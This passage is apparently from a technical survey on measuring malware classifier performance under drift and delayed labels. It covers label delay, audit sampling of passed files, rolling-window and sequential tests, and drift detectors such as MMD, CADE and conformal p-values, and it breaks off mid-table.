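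Malware that gets its label late also tends to be hard for classifiers. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues rescanned every apparently benign file at least 30 days after its first submission and took the labels from reports retrieved after 90 days or more. They also set aside 6,315 files that no product detected at first but that later qualified as malicious. They measured their classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set but 0.572 on the late-detected malware mixed with 303,000 benign files. The small number of malicious files in the mix explains only part of the drop, because an even smaller set of 2,709 files from entirely new families, mixed with the same benign files, gave 0.899.

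### What the delay costs

Late labels slow down retraining, which helps attackers. Miller and colleagues retrained a classifier every week and measured its recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Recall was 76% when the classifier learned only from labels VirusTotal had already produced. It rose to 80% when they supplied the settled label four weeks after a file first appeared, and to 84% when they supplied it after one week. With settled labels from the start, which no company could have, recall was 92%.

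Researchers who train a classifier on today's labels for old files give it information that wasn't available when the files were new. A time-ordered test therefore needs the labels that existed at the time for training and the settled labels for scoring.

In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes simulated the delay in more detail. They sorted Android apps by date into 250 periods of 500 apps and retrained a random forest whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. The detector compared the forest's verdicts with the correct labels. They measured the harm as "exposure", which counts each malicious app once for every period it stays undetected, so an app missed for five periods adds five.

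With immediate labels, retraining roughly halved exposure compared with never updating. Every ten periods of label delay added about 50,000 points to exposure, which would be about 750,000 if nothing were detected. A delay of 81 periods, about a third of the stream, raised exposure by 50%, and retraining brought no benefit at longer delays. With a second drift detector, that limit was 61 periods.

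Botacin and Gomes then limited how many apps could receive a correct label in each period. Capacity to label only 90% of incoming apps was as harmful as a delay of 11 periods, capacity for 50% as harmful as 51 periods, and capacity for 10% as harmful as more than 100. A small shortfall matters because unlabeled apps accumulate. If 500 apps arrive each period and the sandbox handles 450, the backlog grows by 50 per period. After 250 periods it reaches 12,500 apps, which is almost 28 periods of work.

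A second classifier that supplied provisional labels removed most of this harm when capacity was at least 70% of arrivals, but it also needed retraining on correct labels. The simulation's periods have no fixed length in days because Botacin and Gomes found no reliable data on how long security companies wait.

### Recent files or settled labels

A team can measure its classifier's recall on last week's files using the labels available now, or on files from several months ago using settled labels. The first figure is current but usually too high, because the classifier often misses the malware that antivirus products miss.

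In the running example after drift, the classifier flags 700 of 1,000 malicious files, so its true recall is 70%. After one week, antivirus products might have recognised 720 of the 1,000, in line with the 72% figure. If we assume that the classifier flagged 665 of those and missed 55, the measured recall is 665 of 720, or 92%. If the products have recognised 930 files after a month, and we assume that the classifier flagged 695 of those, the measured recall is 75%. If the products recognised flagged and missed files equally often, the measured recall would be 70% from the start.

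Settled labels avoid most of this error but arrive late. In the test on BODMAS files, the classifier's miss rate on known families more than doubled in July 2020. A team that waited 90 days for each label would have seen this in October.

A team can also score each month twice, once on early labels and once on settled ones, and use the usual difference between the two scores to correct the latest month's early score. This correction is least reliable when attackers change their methods, because the difference then changes too. Experts can reliably label recent files without the wait, but only a small number of them.

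### An audit sample of passed files

An audit sample is a random selection of items that goes to independent reviewers whatever the classifier thought of them. Since analysts already review flagged files, the part that matters most is the sample of files passed as benign. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep a copy of every passed file, or enough data to retrieve it, until the audit is over.
2. Draw the sample at random from the complete list.
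3. Mix in some known malware, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is harmless, and hide the scores from them.
4. Have a second expert examine every passed file that the first reviewer calls malicious.
5. Choose in advance how many misses will trigger an alarm.

The fourth step is important because real misses are rare. Miller and colleagues also simulated imperfect reviewers who recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of benign files. In a sample of 1,000 passed files, such a reviewer would wrongly flag about 50, while the sample would contain about three real misses even after drift.

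In the running example, the classifier passes 98,951 files a month before drift, of which 50 (0.05%) are malicious. After drift it passes 99,201 files, of which 300 (0.30%) are malicious. The expected number of misses in a sample is its size times this share, so 1,000 files contain 0.5 misses on average before drift and 3 afterwards. The actual number varies by chance. If λ is the expected number, the probability of finding exactly k is close to

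P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If the alarm triggers at three misses, the chance of detecting the drift is one minus the probability of finding zero, one or two misses. With λ = 3.02, these probabilities are 0.049, 0.147 and 0.222, so the chance of detection is 0.58. The table compares three designs.

| Files labelled | Expected misses, before and after drift | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the drift |
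|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 and 3.0 | 2 misses | 9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 and 3.0 | 3 misses | 1.5% | 58% |
| 3,000 | 1.5 and 9.1 | 5 misses | 2% | 95% |

In a monthly audit, a 9% chance of a false alarm means roughly one a year, and a 2% chance means about one every four years. A team could reasonably choose the first design if investigating an alarm takes little work. Finding no misses is only weak evidence that the drift hasn't happened, because a sample of 1,000 files has a 5% chance of containing none even after the drift.

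The audit also gives an estimate of recall. If the larger sample contains nine misses, the estimated total number of misses is 9/3,000 × 99,201, or about 298. With 700 malicious files flagged, the estimated recall is 700/(700 + 298), or 70%. This estimate is very uncertain. Nine observed misses are compatible with an expected number between about 4 and 17, so recall could be between 55% and 84%.

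At 80 reviews a day, 1,000 files take more than 12 days and 3,000 take more than 37. Reviewing the larger sample every month would therefore take more than a month each time, for experts who also investigate attacks.

Auditing an agent that reviews alerts takes far fewer checks than auditing passed files, because malware is far more common among alerts. In the earlier example, the agent dismissed 124 of 799 alerts, and 35 of those 124 were real threats. A random check of ten dismissals would find at least one real threat about 96% of the time. The same calculation applies to REFINE's sampled checks.

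### Sampling by score band

Most passed files score far below the threshold, so a random sample consists almost entirely of them. If misses are concentrated among the higher scores, it is more efficient to sample that band more heavily and correct for this with weights. Each sampled file's weight is the number of files it represents, which is the number of files in its band divided by the number sampled from that band.

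Suppose 5,000 of the passed files score just below the threshold, and this band contains 80% of the misses. The reviewers label 500 files from each band.

| Band | Passed files after drift | Misses before and after drift | Files labelled | Weight | Misses expected in the sample, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 40 and 240 | 500 | 10 | 4 and 24 |
| All lower scores | 94,201 | 10 and 60 | 500 | about 188 | 0.05 and 0.3 |

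An alarm that triggers at ten misses in the upper band would detect this drift more than 99.9% of the time and give a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months. The 500 labels in the upper band therefore work better for this purpose than 3,000 labels for random files.

The weights also make it possible to estimate the total number of misses:

estimated misses = (10 × misses found in the upper band) + (188 × misses found in the lower band).

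If the reviewers find 24 misses in the upper band and none in the lower one, the estimate is 240 misses and a recall of 74%. Finding just one miss in the lower band as well would raise the estimate to 428 misses and lower the estimated recall by 12 points, to 62%. Over many audits, the estimated number of misses averages out to the true 300. Sampling by band has made the alarm much more sensitive but the recall estimate only somewhat more precise.

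The 500 labels in the lower band are worth keeping, even though they usually turn up no misses. Suppose the 250 additional misses come from a new family that gets very low scores from the classifier. The upper band still contains 40 misses, as it did before the drift, so a team that labels only this band would estimate a recall of 700/740, or 95%, when the true figure is 70%. With 500 labels in the lower band, the team has a 75% chance of finding at least one of the misses there.

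Labelling only uncertain files can also make recall look too low. Suppose that, in the original version of the drift, 100 of the flagged malicious files score just above the threshold. If the team labels the files on both sides of the threshold and computes recall from those files alone, it gets 100 of 340, or 29%. The files near the threshold are the hardest to classify, so this recall does not apply to the rest.

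Active learning relies on uncertain files being useful as training data, but experiments by Botacin and Gomes suggest caution even there. When they requested correct labels only for apps on which the classifier's confidence was below 60%, about 5 of every 500 apps qualified. Exposure was 73% higher than in the ideal case of immediate labels for every app, about as bad as with no response to drift. When they could label 50 apps per period, exposure was 39% above the ideal if they queued every app and 50% above it if they queued only apps with confidence below 80%.

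## Estimating current performance from a rolling window

A team that labels new files every month can estimate its classifier's current performance by pooling the last few months of labeled files and moving this rolling window forward as new labels arrive. A single month usually contains too few malicious files for a precise estimate, while a whole year includes malware that attackers no longer use.

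### The procedure

The team first chooses the length of a period (here one month), the number of periods in the window (k), a floor for recall and a ceiling for the false positive rate. It then repeats these steps every month:

1. Collect the items that first appeared that month and have trustworthy labels. The malicious ones must include files that the classifier passed, from an audit sample or from settled labels.
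2. Record the deployed version's verdict on each item, leaving out any item that was in that version's training or tuning data.
3. Pool the last k months and compute recall from the malicious items and the false positive rate from the benign ones.
4. Compute a 95% confidence interval for each figure, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such samples.
5. Compare the intervals with the floor and the ceiling.
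6. When the next month ends, add its items and drop the oldest month.

Suppose one month yields 100 malicious files and the classifier flags 90 of them. The Wilson formula, a common method for proportions, gives an interval of 83% to 94%. If the floor is 85%, this result is inconclusive because the interval includes the floor. Recall is clearly below the floor only if the classifier catches 78 files or fewer, and clearly above it only if it catches 92 or more. Pooling three such months narrows the inconclusive range to about 81% to 89%. The team should decide in advance how to handle results in this range, for example by labeling more files. If the files come from score bands with different weights, both the estimate and the interval must use the weights.

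The false positive rate is easier to measure because analysts review every flagged file. In the running example, they find 99 false alarms among 99,000 benign files, which gives an interval of about 0.08% to 0.12%. They don't know exactly how many malicious files passed, but whether it was 50 or 300 hardly changes the total of 99,000 benign files. A random sample of 1,000 benign files would contain only about one false alarm, which is compatible with any rate from almost zero to 0.56%.

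### Fixed, sliding and expanding windows

A fixed window always covers the same dates, such as the first three months after deployment. It provides a baseline but cannot reveal a later decline. A sliding window keeps its length and moves forward, as in the procedure above. An expanding window starts at deployment and grows. *Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics* (2026) shows the sliding and expanding views side by side, with a detector's accuracy on every 250 items and on all items so far.

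A team can use a fading factor instead of a window with a hard cutoff. At each step, the team multiplies the weight of every earlier result by a number α below 1, so old results gradually lose influence. The resulting average has a memory of about 1/(1 − α) steps, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026).

The table shows how each method would report a sudden drop. Recall is 95% for twelve months and then 70%, and each month has the same number of malicious files.

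| Months since the drop | Fixed, first three months | Expanding | Sliding, three months | Fading, α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 70% | 77% |
| 6 | 95% | 87% | 70% | 72% |

The expanding window is still 17 points too high after six months. The sliding window is correct after three months, but its recall estimate jumps when an old month with many misses drops out, even though the classifier has not changed. A fading average avoids these jumps and does not require the team to store old results.

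Classifiers that learn continually must also be tested on each item before they train on it. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) calls this prequential evaluation, or test-then-train. Each item is used for testing once, when it is still new to the classifier, as in a time-ordered test. Because the classifier changes as it learns, an expanding average includes the mistakes of its earliest, least trained versions, which makes it a pessimistic estimate of current performance. A sliding window or a fading factor reduces this effect.

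*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) also describes leaving a gap between the training and test data to make them more independent. With malware, the gap should be at least as long as the label delay.

### Choosing the length of the window

A long window contains more files, but some of them are out of date. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, express this trade-off as a bound on the error of an average over the last k periods:

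error ≤ φ(k) + ψ(k)

Here φ(k) is the bias from old data. Applied to recall, it is the largest difference between the current true recall and the true recall in any month of the window. The other term, ψ(k), is the noise from having few files. For outcomes between 0 and 1 it is

ψ(k) = σ √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 2 ln(2/δ) / (3n),

where n is the number of malicious files in the window, σ² is the average variance of the outcomes and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 100 files, a recall of 90% and δ = 0.1, the noise term is about 9 points. The usual standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is only 3 points. The bound is larger because it has to hold with 90% probability.

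The standard error is more useful for choosing a window in an example. Suppose a team has 100 labelled malicious files a month, and recall is near 0.9 and falls by d points each month. A window of k months has a standard error of 3/√k points. Its average file is (k − 1)/2 months old, so the estimate is too high by d(k − 1)/2 points. The typical total error, in points, is

√(9/k + (d(k − 1)/2)²).

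| Window | Noise | Total error if recall falls 2 points a month | Total error if recall falls 0.2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 months | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 months | 1.1 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 0.9 | 11.0 | 1.4 |

A two-month window is best for the fast decline and an eight-month window for the slow one. Using eight months during a fast decline raises the error from 2.3 to 7.1 points, while using two months during a slow decline raises it only from 1.3 to 2.1. A team that doesn't know the rate of decline is therefore safer with two or three months.

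The bound from Han and colleagues gives shorter windows because φ(k) is the largest difference in the window, not the average. Adding d(k − 1) to the standard error gives a best window of one month for the fast decline and four months for the slow one. Their result for periods with equal amounts of data implies that if drift is eight times slower, the best window is about four times as long and the error about half as large.

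### Letting the data choose the window

In practice nobody knows d. Han and colleagues therefore estimate both terms from the data and choose the window with the smallest sum:

1. For every window length k, compute the average outcome and a noise margin based on the variance in the sample.
2. Compare the average with that of every shorter window, and subtract both noise margins from the difference.
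3. Take the largest remainder as the estimated bias, or zero if no remainder is positive.
4. Choose the k with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise margin.

Suppose a classifier catches 95, 94, 96, 95, 71 and 69 of 100 malicious files in six successive months. The table applies the method as Han and colleagues did in their experiments, with δ set to 0.1 and the smaller part of the noise margin left out. All figures are in percentage points.

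| Window | Average recall | Noise margin | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 69.0 | 11.4 | 0 | 11.4 |
| 2 months | 70.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 3 months | 78.3 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 4 months | 82.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 months | 85.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| 6 months | 86.7 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8.7 |

The method chooses four months and reports a recall of 83%, although recall has been about 70% for two months. With 1,000 malicious files a month instead of 100 and the same catch rates, the margins shrink by a factor of about three, and the method correctly chooses two months. The reliability of the adaptive window therefore depends on the number of labels. With 100 malicious files a month, a team would do better to report the averages for one, three and six months side by side. Here they would be 69%, 78% and 87%, a clear sign that recall has fallen.

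Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method's error is at most a constant multiple of the smallest achievable sum φ(k) + ψ(k), apart from a logarithmic factor. The guarantee holds without prior knowledge of how fast or in what pattern the data change. However, the constant matters when samples are small. One step of the proof allows an error of three times the smallest sum of bias and margin, which is more than 20 points in this example. The guarantee also requires larger noise margins than the experiments used. With the larger margins, the method would average all six months and report 87%.

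The proof relies on two main assumptions. The first is that items are independent of one another and, within a period, come from the same distribution, though that distribution may change in any way between periods. The second is that the outcome for each item lies within known limits, which is always true for recall because each malicious file counts as either 1 (caught) or 0 (missed).

Han and colleagues tested the method on real data from outside security. The weekly share of deep learning papers among machine learning preprints changed slowly, and a 64-week window estimated it with an average error of 1.7 thousandths, compared with 6.7 for a one-week window and 2.4 for the adaptive method. Apartment prices in Dubai changed more abruptly, and a 4-month window did best, with an error of 0.069, compared with 0.095 for a 256-month window and 0.071 for the adaptive method. The adaptive method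 was never the best option, but it was closer to the best than a badly chosen fixed window.

### Comparing two versions

After retraining a classifier, a team has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. It can test both versions on the same files, provided the files are newer than both versions' training data. Han and colleagues apply their adaptive window to the difference between the two versions' outcomes on each file, then choose the version with the lower estimated error.

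Estimating the difference between two versions has two advantages. First, if both versions lose 2 points a month but one stays 5 points ahead, the gap does not change, so old files remain useful for estimating it. Second, many files are easy or hard for both versions, and this shared variation cancels out when both judge the same files. Suppose that, of 200 malicious files, the old version catches 170 and the new one 180. If each version had judged a separate sample of 200, the estimated gap would be 5 points with a standard error of 3.3. If they had judged the same files and disagreed on only 14, with the new version right on 12 of those, the standard error would be 1.8.

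The review *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes the McNemar test as a common way to compare two classifiers. The test uses only the files on which they disagree. If two versions were equally good, one of them would be right on at least 12 of 14 such files about 1% of the time. To compare more than two versions, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons.

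The comparison also has to include the false positive rate. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a static classifier and a monthly retrained one on BODMAS files, with thresholds that gave a false positive rate of 0.1% on the training data. In February 2020 the static version caught 98.6% of the malware and the retrained one caught 95.9%. But the static version wrongly flagged 0.62% of the benign files, about six times the intended rate, while the retrained version flagged only 0.03%. In the running example, that would be 614 false alarms a month for the static version and 30 for the retrained one. The static version's recall is higher at least partly because it flags files more readily, so a fair comparison would first set both thresholds to the same false positive rate.

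### Bursts, late labels and rare malware

Malware often arrives in bursts of near-identical files, so the files are not independent. Suppose that 50 of the month's 100 malicious files are copies of one program and the other 50 are unrelated. The classifier will probably catch all of the copies or none. The standard error of the recall is then 15 points instead of 3, as large as it would be with about four independent files. An ordinary confidence interval would be far too narrow because it assumes independence.

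The team can group near-identical files and count each group once, or compute the interval by resampling whole groups. If it counts each group once, recall reflects how many different threats the classifier recognises rather than how much malware got through. Reporting recall both per file and per group lets the team tell whether a drop comes from a single large campaign or a broad decline.

Labels that arrive late cause a different error. The formula from Han and colleagues assigns no bias to the latest month, but the first labels to arrive tend to make recall look too high. The adaptive method cannot correct this because it treats the latest labels as accurate.

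Waiting for labels to settle makes the window older. If labels take three months to settle and recall falls by 2 points a month, the best window is a single month, and its typical error is 6.7 points, compared with 2.3 without the delay.

Malware is also rare in many streams. If 1% of files are malicious, a random sample needs 10,000 files to include about 100 malicious ones. With 10 malicious files a month and recall falling by 2 points a month, the best window is four months, and its estimate still has a typical error of 5.6 points. Confidence intervals are wide, so a classifier that catches all 10 malicious files in a month could have a true recall as low as 69%.

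Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose a way to monitor classifiers that rarely make errors. They divide the items into groups, as in sampling by score band, and within each group they more often pick items the model seems unsure about. They then weight the sampled items to correct for the uneven selection. For a handwritten-digit classifier with a 1% error rate, the estimate's mean squared error with 100 labels was about one-ninth of that from random sampling, so random sampling would have needed roughly nine times as many labels to match it.

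The gain varied, and on a smaller set of digits, uneven selection without groups did better than the combination. As with sampling by score band, the method would help least against malware that the classifier labels benign with high confidence.

### Looking at the same metric again and again

If each monthly check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, twelve independent checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Rolling windows overlap, so successive checks are not independent and the yearly risk is smaller, but still well above 5%.

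Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, measured how repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. They simulated daily monitoring with overlapping data, a method they developed for smartphone data from psychiatric patients. When each daily check had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one was 18% over one week and 26% to 31% over two weeks. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of checks. With a target of 20% over a week, this correction was too strict, producing false alarms in 9% of runs and detecting a moderate change in 40%. A threshold that Martin and colleagues calibrated by simulation reached the 20% target and detected the change in 66% of runs.

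*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to classifiers that flag harmful conversations with language models. It sets the alarm threshold using 4,000 artificial streams drawn from the first 2,000 items after deployment. This works only if performance is stable over those items, because any drift that has already begun will be counted as normal when the threshold is set.

Frequent checks with standard tests lead to more false alarms. In simulations from *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), two standard tests compared identical streams after every new pair of observations, with a 5% false alarm risk at each check. In 100 runs, one raised 64 false alarms and the other 57. A sequential test, which remains valid however often it is run, raised none. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the false alarm rate of repeated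 standard tests approaches 100% if monitoring continues indefinitely.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a sequential test for deployed models. It works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled data from before deployment and compute an upper bound for the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 points, so that harmless changes do not raise an alarm.
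3. After each new label or batch of labels, compute a lower bound for the average error rate since deployment. The bound is wide enough to hold at all times at once.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the average error rate never exceeds the limit, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the team chooses. The team can also use a fixed floor, such as 85% recall. Labels may arrive late or in batches, and the data may drift, but the items must be independent.

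The test's main weakness is that it tracks the average since deployment, which amounts to an expanding window. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of malware for twelve months and then 30%, and the limit is 15%. The average miss rate does not exceed the limit until more than eight months after the change, so even a test with perfect information would not raise an alarm before then. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which then only ensures that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, or 50 months with monthly steps and δ = 2%.

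A newer test by Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitors the current error rate and does not assume independent items. It resembles a bet against the claim that the classifier is good enough. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and, for each labelled item, multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict, ε is the permitted error rate and λ is the size of the bet. An alarm follows when the stake reaches 1/δ. If the classifier stays within the limit, the bettor has no way to win on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

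For a miss rate limit of 15% and a suspected rate of 30%, the best λ is about 1.18. Each missed file then doubles the stake, and each caught file multiplies it by 0.82. With δ = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. If the classifier does miss 30% of malicious files, the stake typically reaches 20 after 40 to 50 of them, about half a month's supply in the earlier example.

At a miss rate of 5%, the same bet shrinks the stake by about 14% per file. After a year at that rate, almost none of the stake would be left, and the test would take very long to detect a later decline. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust λ as they go and bet nothing while the average error is below the limit. Computing this average over a sliding window makes the test react faster, but they warn that it also makes false alarms more likely.

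Bursts remain a problem even though this test allows dependent items. Five missed copies of one program in a row would raise the stake from 1 to 32 and trigger the alarm. This is not a false alarm by the test's definition, because after the first miss the next copy was almost certain to be missed too. But the team is dealing with a single campaign, so it still needs to group near-identical files.

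Labels from a model can make a sequential test somewhat faster. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses an auxiliary model to label many items and a few correct labels to remove that model's bias. For example, if the model's labels imply an error rate of 8% on the items without correct labels and 6% on the items with them, and the true rate on the latter is 10%, the corrected estimate is 8 + (10 − 6) = 12%. In an experiment that monitored a language model answering questions, the true error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a test using only the correct labels raised one at about step 530.

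*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library with a similar monitor for weekly batches and a fixed threshold. The monitor's guarantee is approximate and requires enough labels in each batch. A week with two or three malicious files would not provide enough.

### Results by family and by version

A classifier can have high overall recall and still perform poorly on new malware families, as Saul and colleagues showed in their test on BODMAS files. In November 2019, the static classifier in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* also caught 97.8% of all malware but only 70% of the malware from new families. An attack on a particular organisation may well use malware from a new family.

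Few teams have enough labels to measure recall separately for each malware family. The Windows dataset used for *LFreeDA* has at least 81 families each month, and between 27% and 50% of them were absent the month before. A sample of 100 labelled files would average about one file per family. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) reports that weekly windows left some families with few or no files, and that its drift signals for individual families were most reliable with two-month windows.

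A practical compromise is to report recall for each of the few largest families, for all other known families combined, and for new families. These figures are better for diagnosis than for alarms, because a team that checked 20 families a month with a 5% false-alarm risk for each would get about one false alarm a month.

How a filter treats benign files can also depend on the toolchain, meaning the compilers and other programs that turn source code into software. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a filter that sends suspicious files to a sandbox sent 0.09% of the benign files built with familiar toolchains but 29.9% of those built with an unfamiliar one. A company that adopts software from a new supplier could see a similar jump, and breaking the results down by toolchain or supplier would reveal the cause.

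Results from different versions should also stay separate. If one version had a recall of 80% in January and February and its successor reached 92% in March, a three-month window would give 84%, which is wrong for both. If the team retrains the classifier every month, the combined figure describes the retraining process as a whole, but not the current version. To estimate the current version's recall, the team can only use files newer than that version's training data, so each update shortens the usable window and widens the interval.

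Besides a monthly percentage, the team should store a record of each labelled item with the date it first appeared, its label with the label's source and date, its family, the score, the verdict, the threshold and the classifier's version. With the scores, the team can later compute what recall would have been at another threshold. For an agent pipeline, the record should also include the language model's exact version, its instructions and the state of the threat feeds, so that the team can rerun old items under the original conditions.

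## Detecting drift before labels arrive

Labels can take weeks or months to settle, but a file's features and the classifier's score are available as soon as the file arrives, so researchers have designed drift signals that use only features and scores. Some signals compare batches of files and flag a period of possible drift, which prompts a team to reassess the classifier. Others examine each file separately and mark unreliable verdicts. Alharbi and Syed plan to use both kinds in a system for ranking suspicious Windows files, to identify which verdicts to distrust and when to distrust the whole model.

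### Comparing batches of files

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of files would be if both came from the same distribution. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between any two files a and b,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between their feature values. The similarity is 1 for identical files and close to 0 for very different ones. Berruz Chungata and colleagues set the scale σ to the median distance between files. For n older files x and m newer files x′, the discrepancy is

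MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) × Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) × Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(nm) × Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

The first two sums run over pairs of different files within a batch, and the last runs over all pairs of one older and one newer file. If nothing has changed, files resemble the other batch as much as their own, and the result is close to zero. For example, if two older files have values of 0 and 1 for a single feature, and two newer files have values of 3 and 4, the median distance is 2.5. The similarity within each batch is 0.67 and the average similarity across batches is 0.06, so MMD² is 0.67 + 0.67 − 0.13 = 1.21.

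To decide whether a value is large, the computer shuffles the files between the two batches many times and recomputes the discrepancy each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least the original value, and the detector raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level. Four files can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value in the example cannot be lower than 1/3. Berruz Chungata and colleagues use batches of 50. At a level of 5%, about one in twenty batches raises an alarm even when the data has not changed.

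Their second detector is a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around the bulk of the older files. Files outside the boundary are outliers. The detector computes

r = number of outliers / number of files inside the boundary

for the older batch and for the next one, and raises an alarm if the two ratios differ by more than a threshold. With 5 outliers among 50 older files, r is 5/45, or 0.11. With 14 among the next 50, it is 14/36, or 0.39. The model needs retraining only after an alarm, which made this the fastest of the three detectors that Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared.

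The third detector comes from Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*. It sorts files into clusters and measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. If a is a file's average distance to the other files in its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the file's silhouette coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

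A file with a = 2 and b = 8 has a coefficient of 0.75. The detector clusters the first and second batches together, then the second and third, and raises an alarm if the average coefficient changes by more than a threshold. The clustering method starts from random centres and can give different clusters for the same files, so the average may change slightly without any drift.

The choice of reference data also affects whether a detector catches slow drift. In these experiments, the MMD and silhouette detectors compare neighbouring batches, so a slow drift may never produce a step large enough for an alarm. The one-class model keeps its old boundary until an alarm occurs, so small changes can add up until they trigger one. Alharbi and Syed plan to compare every week with a fixed window from before the test period.

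Both teams judged their detectors by the accuracy of classifiers retrained after each alarm, which the next section covers. Their batches were much more uniform than a real stream because each contained Android malware from a single family. Someone had therefore already identified the family, and the classifiers only had to tell families apart. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also used the test results to choose the detectors' settings.

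In the running example, where 1% of files are malicious, batches of 50 consecutive files would contain an average of one malicious file per two batches. A batch that covers a whole month does not help, because the 250 newly missed files are only 0.25% of the total. If 10% of all files normally fall outside the one-class boundary and all 250 move outside it, r rises from 0.111 to 0.114. That increase of 0.003 is below 0.01, the smallest threshold in the experiments. Testing only the flagged files would give malware more weight, but it would leave out the missed files.

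A more useful test would set every detector to the same false alarm rate and measure how long each takes to raise an alarm after a real decline in performance. Alharbi and Syed have specified such a test on EMBER2024, with an alarm based on labelled performance for comparison, but have not yet reported results. Half of EMBER2024's test files are malware, so even a good result would not show that the detectors work when malware is rare.

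### Distance from known classes

A neural network's confidence usually comes from a function called softmax, which makes the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. As a result, the network can assign high confidence to a file that belongs to none of the classes. If it was trained only on malware families A and B, it may label a file from a new family as A with 95% confidence because the file looks slightly more like A than B.

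Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, measure instead how far a file lies from each known class. They train a neural network to compress a file's features into a few numbers, so that files from the same class end up close together and files from different classes end up far apart. The training uses the labels of the old files, but new files need none. The detector then works as follows:

1. For each class, compute the centre and the distance of every training file from it.
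2. Take the median of these distances, and the median amount by which they deviate from it. Multiply the latter by a constant, usually about 1.48.
3. For a new file, subtract the class's median distance from the file's own distance and divide the absolute difference by the result of step 2.
4. Repeat for every class and keep the smallest score. If it exceeds 3.5, mark the file as drifting.

Suppose the training files of a class lie at a median distance of 2 from its centre, with a median deviation of 0.5. A new file at distance 5 scores (5 − 2) / (1.4826 × 0.5), or about 4, where 1.4826 is the standard scaling constant for the median deviation. The detector marks the file as drifting if it also scores above 3.5 for every other class. Dividing by the median deviation gives a class with widely spread files a wider limit than a tight one.

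Yang and colleagues report that CADE detected families missing from its training data with an average F1 of at least 0.96 on Android malware and network attacks. On a security company's Windows malware, they trained CADE on ten families and tested it on 160 new ones, with an F1 of 0.95. Every file in the Windows test was malware, so a classifier that only had to separate malware from benign files could have been right about many of the files CADE flagged. Yang and colleagues treated changes within known families as secondary to new families, although such changes caused most of the static classifier's losses on BODMAS.

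### Conformal p-values and withheld verdicts

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, introduced another way to judge a single file, which Barbero and colleagues later developed into Transcendent. Both use conformal evaluation, which compares a new file with older files of the class that the classifier has assigned to it. The comparison needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the less typical a file is of its class. For a classifier that outputs a probability of malware, that probability can serve as the nonconformity score for files it calls benign. The p-value is then

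p = (number of calibration files with an equal or higher nonconformity score) / (number of calibration files).

The calibration files have known labels and were not used in training. If p is below the threshold for the assigned class, the system withholds the verdict and sends the file for further analysis.

Suppose a classifier calls a file benign if its score is below 0.5. The ten benign calibration files have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.35, and the threshold for benign verdicts is p = 0.2.

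| New file's score | Calibration files at or above it | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
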